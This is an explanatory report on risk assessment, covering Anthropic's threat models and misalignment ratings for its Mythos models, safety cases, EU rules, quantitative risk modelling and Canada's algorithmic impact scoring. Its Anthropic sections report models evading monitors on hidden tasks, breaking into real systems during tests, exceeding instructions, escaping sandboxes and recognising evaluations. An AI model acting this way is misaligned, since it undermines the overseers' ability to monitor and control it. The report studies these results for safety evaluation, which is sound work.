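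Matrices remain popular, and IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, includes them as a quick way to rank risks and display the result. They also help groups discuss hazards. If an engineer and a recruiter put the same hazard in different cells, they can discuss why they disagree, and the group can set aside hazards that everyone places in the lowest-risk corner. Cox asked assessors to use matrices cautiously and to explain clearly the judgements behind each one, but he did not ask for a ban. These arguments are convincing for a first sorting of hazards. They are weak when an assessor uses a matrix to decide which of two risks to spend money on, or whether a system is safe enough to release, because the assessor could make a better decision from the underlying estimates.

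### From threat model to release: Claude Mythos 5.2

Article 9 applies to high-risk systems with a particular use. Developers of general-purpose models follow other procedures, which they have largely written themselves. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of one new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access.

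Anthropic publishes its risk assessments in two kinds of document. A risk report covers all its models at a given date, and a system card for each new model explains whether the report's conclusions still hold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. The company starts from threat models, which describe how a catastrophe might happen. It pairs most of them with a capability threshold, the point at which a model is capable enough to make the threat serious.

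| Threat | What a model would have to be like | Verdict in November |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Anthropic has treated recent models as crossing the threshold |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | Not crossed |
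| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it has access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and hide it | Applies, with a "low" risk |
| Automated research | It replaces Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Not crossed |

Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides this threat into eight pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's systems. These pathways correspond to the scenarios in an ordinary risk assessment.

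In the tests concerning known weapons, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a virology test with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Another test required it to design DNA fragments that would pass the screening of companies that make DNA to order, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards. Once those safeguards are in place, the company spends less effort on determining exactly where the model falls relative to the threshold.

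The CB-2 threshold depends much more on judgement. The 5.2 card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that teams had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews these cards, agrees that the model does not cross the threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it did. Unless that is decided in advance, the developer can explain away each improvement.

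The safeguards include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection of the model against theft. An assessor has to check that they are in effect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security aspects of the report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A residual-risk estimate that assumed the classifiers were running was wrong for those chats, however good the classifiers were.

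The release decision also takes into account the drawbacks of too much caution. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, the change helped many harmless users without helping attackers.

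Withholding a model from the public removes only part of the misalignment risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that appears stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic has not released. The August report still covers this model because most of the risk pathways arise inside the developer's own organization.

### What "low" means without a probability

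Anthropic does not give a probability for "low" risk. The word could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of contributing to a global catastrophe, which most people would probably find unacceptable, or a one-in-a-million chance, which many would accept.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on its model Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept the rating at "very low" for Mythos Preview, although the company considered the risk higher than before. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and, in its *System Card* (2026), for Opus 5.5.

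Anthropic explains that it changed the rating in August because it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it still believed that its arguments probably supported a lower rating. The new rating did not come from a calculation, and it reflects the company's confidence as well as the size of the risk. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, but readers cannot tell how much of a "low" rating is due to the risk itself and how much to the company's uncertainty.

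Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, listed in the August report. It separately assesses known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause and whether safeguards would stop it. It answers in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which are too vague to multiply into an overall probability. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" left a 20% chance that safeguards would fail, the result would be 0.2%. With 5% and 40%, which also fit the phrases, it would be 2%.

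The assessment depends mostly on Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to secretly evade the company's oversight. Many of the other claims rely on Anthropic not having observed serious misalignment, which would be weak evidence if a model could hide its misalignment.

The evidence for Claim 1 became somewhat weaker in September. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better than Mythos Preview in tests of covert ability. In one of them, LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview had succeeded in up to 15% of attempts. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% when it reasoned before acting and 22% when it did not. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release.

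Counting the stronger monitor is fair because the rating concerns residual risk. But the argument relies on comparing a model with its predecessor, much as the FDA compares a device with its predicate, and in both cases small losses can add up. The alignment-risk section of the 5.2 card again updates earlier conclusions. A fixed limit, such as a maximum success rate for hidden tasks, would prevent this drift.

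Other evidence comes from searching records of what models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a batch containing the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic therefore had an undiscovered break-in in its records when it rated the risk "very low" in April. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence, although that search could also have missed a serious incident.

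In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The result is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it shows that such behaviour can occur without a configuration error.

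The most encouraging result for Mythos 5.2 comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Pogorelec reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement. The result supports the rating but doesn't strengthen Claim 1, the weakest part of the argument, because it concerns the model's inclination to overstep, while Claim 1 concerns its ability to do so undetected. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model often recognises tests, which complicates the result, and that this seemed to influence a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts.

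Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment, but describes borderline decisions of this kind as "a function of vibes". That is unkind to the people who ran the tests, but accurate about the last step, which is a judgement by people who know the models well and whose employer wants to sell them. Anthropic has, however, published more of the reasoning behind that judgement than a bare rating would require.

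### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model builds a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, the test proves that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, too little time or a badly worded request. Proving that a model cannot do something would require ruling out every better way of testing it.

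Anthropic's own tests show how a score can understate what a model is able to do. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and can earn up to 16 markers of progress on each flaw. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80. On the same flaws, its average rose to 12.61 when software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early. In the tests on biological weapons, ordinary versions of the model sometimes refused to answer, which looks like inability in the scores. The testers therefore used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, though even that version sometimes refused.

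The results for Mythos 5.2 show the same problem. The teams whose plans scored so low for feasibility also reported serious practical difficulties, some of which the card attributes to the software around the model. Better software might raise the scores. The reliability of a reassuring result therefore depends on how well evaluators brought out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation.

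An assessment can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average, an evaluator who tries five times will see no successes about 97.5% of the time. An attacker who can try a thousand times will almost certainly succeed.

A high score does not always mean that the model can do the task the test is meant to measure. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking in the DNA-screening test may pass designs that would not yield a working virus and reject some that would. A success proves a capability when the test directly checks the outcome, such as whether an exploit retrieves a secret file.

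The CB-2 verdict is the less secure of the two weapons verdicts because it relies on the model's weaknesses, such as its lack of original ideas. For CB-1, Anthropic assumes the model has the ability and relies on safeguards, so misjudging the model matters little. Anthropic has added a margin of safety on CB-2 by giving its strongest models wider biological safeguards than the verdict requires.

### Safety cases

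A safety case is a single document that sets out the whole argument for a system's safety. Its author states a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for our staff to use", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators had to explain why their own platform was safe, because complying with a general list of rules does not establish that.

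*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 is an argument from inability, which gets weaker as models improve. Its verdict on CB-1 is an argument from control, and the eleven-month classifier gap was a flaw in that argument.

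A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe, and had left about 40% of the hazards open. A safety case is therefore most useful when it states what would prove it wrong and someone with no stake in the release tries to disprove it.

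OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review matters because a misaligned model could do much of its damage inside the company, before any customer uses it. The August report shows that Anthropic also reviews models before internal use.

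### Model reports under the EU code of practice

The EU asks for something similar from the developers of the most powerful models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it as a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its scaling policy, to follow the code.

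A company that signs this chapter must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines risk tiers in advance, at least partly in terms of capabilities, and decides which tiers it will accept. It then sends a model report to the EU's AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold.

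That last requirement partly addresses Mowshowitz's question about which results would change the verdict. But companies send the reports to the AI Office, and the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The code also allows them to express the estimated risk in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A company can therefore comply by rating a risk "low" without a number to support the rating, or by using the kind of matrix Cox criticised.

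### Putting numbers on AI risk

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) illustrate a numerical alternative in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each dividing an attack into steps, and then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

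Suppose 100 groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do €1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is €20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to €54 million, although none of the three changes looks dramatic.

Uncertainty multiplies as well. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low. Such extremes are unlikely because all four errors would have to be in the same direction. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values to see how the results spread. With independent errors, the typical range would be closer to a factor of nine in each direction. This is still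 wide, but it is more informative than "low" and shows which factor most needs better data.

The inputs came mainly from human judgement. Barrett and colleagues consulted experts in a Delphi study, where participants answer alone, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This prevents the most senior person from dominating the discussion, but the group can still agree on a wrong answer. Barrett and colleagues also used language models to imitate experts, which is inexpensive but likely to reproduce opinions that were common in the training data.

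One way to check experts is to include questions whose answers the organisers already know. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the organisers give more weight to those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. With ten such questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about one and has about a 1 in 600 chance of missing five or more. But nobody has test questions about events comparable to an AI catastrophe, and someone who estimates ordinary cybercrime well may be bad at estimating an unprecedented disaster.

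Careful people can still disagree widely about the largest risks after long discussion. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other topics put it at 0.38%. The gap hardly narrowed over months of discussion.

A company's internal numbers need checking too. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, examined a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other things, it objected to the small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions in a survey of staff about their use of the model. In another Anthropic survey, staff estimated that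 Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, an estimate METR suspected was too high.

The same threat model has one of the assessment's few numerical criteria, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. That decision is defensible because the central estimate is just under 2, but the range extends well above 2. If Anthropic wanted to be as cautious here as it is with known weapons, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

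A forecast that gives dates and probabilities can be checked against later events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. With strong safeguards, it fell back to 0.4%. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests showed that a model had done so by April 2025. The experts were wrong about the date, but readers could tell which of their risk estimates now applied.

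## How an impact assessment is scored

Federal officials complete Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment by answering a fixed set of questions. Each answer earns points, and the total places the project in one of four impact levels. Departments publish the completed forms, so outsiders can redo the sum and see how a different answer would have changed the result. They can't do this for Anthropic's "low" rating, which did not come from a calculation.

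The questionnaire supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions about clients. This includes systems that use hand-written rules as well as those that use machine learning. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to find out its duties, and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second version.

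### From answers to a level

The previous version of the questionnaire had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The current version is longer, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides its points as follows.

| Part | Subjects | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients, public scrutiny | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
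| Algorithm | Whether officials can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on people and the environment, how long they last, performance for different groups | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, measures against bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Who was consulted, when, and what came of it | 4 | 10 |
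| Other safeguards | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 65 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **75** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum (60 of 75), deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
3. Divide the result by 169. A project with up to 25% is at Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

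Mitigation therefore brings either the full deduction or none. An imaginary project with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III. It stays there with 59 mitigation points, but with 60 its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it moves down to Level II. The deduction changes the level only for projects slightly above a boundary, which for the one between Levels II and III means raw scores from 51% to about 59%.

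### The duties at each level

The table gives the main duties in the 2023 version of the directive. The Secretariat has since revised the text, but the duties still increase with the level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
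| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks |
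| Approval | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

A department can avoid the peer review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The requirements increase most from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the department's top official must approve the system. In the imaginary project, a difference of one mitigation point determines whether those two duties apply. Carrying out the duties does not lower the level, since only a new assessment can do that.

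### A work permit assessment, answer by answer

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) sorts several kinds of application automatically. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, its tool for visitor visas approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then checks admissibility, including security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. IRCC rated the tool at Level II. The peer review accompanying IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) of the tool dates from 2018, a year before the directive took effect, and IRCC acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

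IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists the points given for each answer about two closely related tools that handle work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools sort applications by complexity and approve eligibility for the simplest ones. They cannot refuse an application or recommend refusing it. IRCC staff wrote the tools' rules by hand, and officers make all final decisions.

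The department used the previous questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points.

| Part | Points | Maximum | Answers that added most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 | Very high stakes (4), intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3) |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | None |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Immigration services (1) |
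| Impact | 20 | 42 | Assessments need judgement (4), developers and users are in different parts of the department (4) |
| Data | 22 | 44 | Personal information (4), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4) |
| **Total** | **52** | **126** | |

The raw score of 52 is 41% of the maximum, which makes the project Level II. Its 35 mitigation points are 76% of the maximum, two short of the 37 needed for the deduction. IRCC had not completed a privacy impact assessment and did not plan to remove identifying details from the data. Answering "yes" on both items would have added the two missing points. The deduction would have lowered the score to 35%, which is still Level II.

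At Level II, IRCC had to consult at least one expert and publish the findings, analyse the effects on different groups, tell applicants about the tools, explain each refusal individually and give its staff documentation. It did not need approval from its top official. The directive also allowed fully automatic decisions at this level, but IRCC went further than required and left final decisions to officers.

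Changing one answer makes little difference to this project's result. If IRCC had denied that the stakes were very high, the score would have been 48, or 38%. If it had instead rated the effect on applicants' economic interests as "very high", which is worth 4 points rather than the 1 point for the answer it chose, the score would have been 55, or 44%. Both scores are still Level II. The project would need 13 more points than it received to reach 51%, and no answer on the form is worth more than 4.

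A consistent change to several answers affects the score more. IRCC wrote that the stakes were very high, but also that the effects on rights, on equality and dignity, on health and on economic interests would each be "little to no impact". These answers are compatible only if the first describes the permit decision and the others describe the tools. IRCC reasons that tools which can only approve do no harm. That is fair for the approved applicants, but the others wait for an officer, and a badly written rule could keep people in that queue who should have passed through quickly. If IRCC had answered "very high" for all four effects, the score would be 64, or 50.8%, which falls between the published end of Level II at 50% and the start of Level III at 51%.

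A similar tool also received a Level II rating under the current questionnaire. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69 for software that approves the eligibility of routine applications from students. The raw score is 34% of the new maximum. The mitigation score qualifies for the deduction, which lowers the result to 29%, still Level II.

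### One answer near a boundary

One answer can change the impact level of a project that scores close to a boundary. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that sorts old employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the claims with no predicted change and assign officers to the rest. The project scored 30 of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I but close to the boundary with Level II.

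The department had answered that the project was not in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A "yes" would have added 3 points, bringing the score to 33, or 26.2%, and moving the project to Level II. Among other duties, Level II would have required an expert review, notices to claimants and an analysis of the effects on different groups. The department had not done such an analysis of its data.

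Employment and Social Development Canada answered "yes" to this question in an earlier assessment of a similar model for the same insurance programme, and that project was at Level II. The same official completed both forms, and the whole set of duties depended on how that person interpreted "intense" scrutiny. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and nothing suggests that anyone chose the later "no" to avoid work.

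### What the score measures

In the insurance assessment, 18 of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and whether it connects to other IT systems. A connection to another system was worth 4 points, as much as a "very high" impact on people's rights. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The weights are therefore a policy judgement about which projects deserve attention, not an estimate of how much harm each feature causes.

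Departments can answer every question without measuring an error rate. The current questionnaire has questions on performance for different groups and on measures to ensure accuracy, but the Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict on mitigation questions, where a department gets no points for a safeguard it is unsure about, but lenient on risk questions, where a department that has not looked into a risk gets the same points as one that looked and found none.

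The insurance forms mention accuracy only in an unscored text box. Both give the rate at which the model identifies claims with no change in benefits as 90%, and the earlier one also gives the probability of a change as "around 10%". If that means that one recalculation in ten changes a benefit, closing every claim without reading it would also be right 90% of the time. If it means that the model is wrong about one in ten of the claims it would close, then 10,000 of every 100,000 closed claims should have stayed open. The department put the median loss to a claimant wrongly denied an increase at $300 and the average at $900. The score is the same under either reading, and would be even if the model were right only 60% of the time, unless the department then chose a different answer about the model's effects.

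The score works better as a way of sorting projects than as a measurement. Departments can use it to decide how much scrutiny a project needs before anyone has built the system. There is no error rate to report at that stage, so a Level II score is not evidence that the system works, even moderately well. The assessment is also quick. The Government of Canada's previous online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, took at least 35 minutes. The directive separately requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias before launch, at every impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to those tests.

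### The EU's version has no score

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the EU's AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Article 27 departs from that approach because it concerns where an organisation will use a system. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from three groups that deploy the high-risk systems listed in Annex III: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

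Most private employers therefore don't have this duty, even though hiring tools are high-risk. The imaginary chain of care homes from the first section might be an exception, because the Act's preamble counts social services among public services. A supermarket using the same CV-ranking tool would not have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27.

The deployer has to describe:

1. the work processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
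2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the kinds of people and groups whom this use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal responsibilities and ways to complain

An impact assessment under Article 27 has no points or levels, so a single answer cannot move a system to a higher level. Serious risks also don't automatically trigger a requirement such as a second reviewer or a human decision-maker. If a care home wrote that an AI tool would probably disadvantage people returning to work after years of caring for a relative, Article 27 alone would not determine whether it should go ahead.

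The assessment applies to the first use, and the deployer must update it when circumstances change. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but a provider's assessment could miss the local conditions that the procedure is meant to capture because the provider doesn't know them. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of the points, the deployer only has to add the rest.

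The results go to the national market surveillance authority, on a template that the EU's AI Office must supply. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but police and migration authorities are exempt from this. An EU counterpart of Canada's visa and work permit tools would therefore leave much less on the public record. As of December 2026, nobody has to complete the assessment yet, because the EU postponed Article 27 and other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027.

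Organisations outside these groups can use ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve and how to record foreseeable benefits and harms, and it includes a sample template. Like Article 27, it prescribes no scoring formula. Because it contains guidance rather than requirements, a company cannot be certified against it, but an assessment that follows it can serve as evidence for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment.

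### Impacts and harms

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) object that an assessment by any of these methods, scored or not, can be complete and still miss harms that people suffer. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields, such as environmental protection, and distinguish harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are categories that assessors construct so that an organisation can record harm, compare it and act on it. Assessors choose which harms become impacts, and their choice reflects what the organisation understands and can easily measure.

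In Canada's forms, for example, the earlier insurance assessment had questions about the decision's effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, but none about its effects on equality, dignity, privacy or autonomy. The later assessment had such a question. If the first model had treated claimants in a humiliating way, no question would have scored that separately. A year or two later, the same treatment could have raised the score by up to 4 points.

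Economic harm raises the same difficulty. The department described the worst case as a median loss of $300 and concluded that the economic impact was little to none. That is probably right for most people, but $300 can matter a great deal to someone who has missed a rent payment, and the median doesn't show who loses the money.

Metcalf and colleagues do not dispute that every assessment made before release has to use constructs, since the harms have not happened yet. They want assessors to construct impacts as close as possible to the harms people experience, and to let affected communities help decide what counts. They also argue that an assessment creates accountability only if someone outside the organisation can demand changes. Canada's form does rather poorly on that point. The department answers the questions about itself, and the peer reviewer it consults at Level II may come from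 another part of government. For example, data scientists at the foreign ministry carried out IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

### What an imperfect assessment can still change

The American legal scholar Selbst starts from similar doubts in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) but is more hopeful. He writes mainly about private companies, which regulators must rely on because only the developers know how they built a system and which alternatives they rejected. Companies will interpret any duty to assess in light of their own concerns, above all profit and avoiding liability, and some will treat it as a form to fill in.

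Selbst separates two aims of impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about social effects early enough to change the design, which he expects to be difficult in the short term for the reasons just given. The second is to document what developers considered, tested and decided, so that regulators and the public can learn from it. This second aim can succeed even if many companies comply half-heartedly, since an incomplete record is still more than regulators would otherwise have. He argues that routinely documenting these choices may, over time, also change what engineers regard as normal professional work, which would help with the first aim.

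Canada's experience supports the argument about records. Departments do not always publish the assessments they should, but according to Kaye, IRCC's assessments are the main public source of information about the systems that affect immigration lawyer William Tao's clients. When IRCC published an additional analysis of its tool for the youth work programme, lawyers learned that travel history, requests for medical examinations and country of origin influenced how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers need such facts to ask whether a particular rule is fair.

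The Secretariat has also learned from running the system. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews or complete them by a particular date. The 2023 directive required both publication and completion before launch.

There is less evidence for the first aim. Deshaies, who helps to oversee the tool, told Kaye that assessments had improved over five years, and that IT departments without legal or social expertise had often produced the early ones. Deshaies has an interest in the tool's success, and the reported improvement is in how departments assess systems rather than in how they design them. The insurance and work permit forms list many safeguards, but no feature that the department dropped or redesigned because of the questionnaire. Selbst's case for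 early effects on design is plausible, since a team that must explain why it is automating has to come up with reasons, but these forms cannot confirm it.

### What affected people know

Testers can measure how often a tool makes a particular mistake, but someone first has to decide which mistakes to count. People affected by the decisions often know of other mistakes. For work permits, a test could compare the tool's approvals with those of experienced officers, as IRCC does. An applicant might explain that her employer won't keep staff whose papers have expired, even if the law lets them continue working while they wait. A tool that agreed with officers every time could still harm her by sending her application to the slow queue and delaying it.

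Affected people can also tell assessors whether a safeguard is usable. IRCC noted that refused applicants can reapply within 90 days or go to the Federal Court, and counted the effects as reversible. Testing on old applications would not show whether someone with little money and an expiring permit can actually go to court, which depends on lawyers' fees, language and fear of the authorities.

The people consulted may also object to a system's purpose. Before its pilot, Amsterdam asked welfare recipients whether a city should use software to look for fraud among people on welfare. Accuracy figures cannot settle that question. Consulting people about it gives them a say in what the authorities do to them, which is different from collecting missing facts.

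People who attend a consultation may differ from those who are too busy, ill or frightened to come, and none of them can know from experience how often an unreleased system will fail. If three applicants mention long career gaps, the assessor knows to test how the system handles them, but still needs the test to find out whether the problem affects 3% or 60% of applicants with such gaps.

Canada now gives consultation more weight. Under the previous questionnaire, a department earned one of 46 points for consulting anyone inside government and another for consulting anyone outside it. IRCC got its outside point for consulting academics, unions, other governments and immigration lawyers, and did not list applicants. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted nobody outside government and lost only one point. Consultation is now worth 10 points out of 75, and departments must say when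 it took place, whether it revealed concerns and how they will deal with the feedback. But the full 15% deduction requires only 60 points and the other safeguards are worth 65, so a department can still earn it without consulting anyone its system will affect.

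## How well predicted impacts match what happens

An impact assessment made before release is a forecast that anyone with the right records can check once the system is in use. Few organisations publish enough for outsiders to do this. The best-documented exception is Smart Check, a welfare fraud model that Amsterdam tested in 2023. The city wrote down what it expected, ran the model on real applications and later helped journalists examine the results. Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record, as researchers have compared its predictions with outcomes for decades.

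### What Amsterdam expected of Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted an AI system called Smart Check to decide which applications to send to investigators, instead of the caseworker.

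The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out nationality and gender, avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose scores staff can trace back to individual facts.

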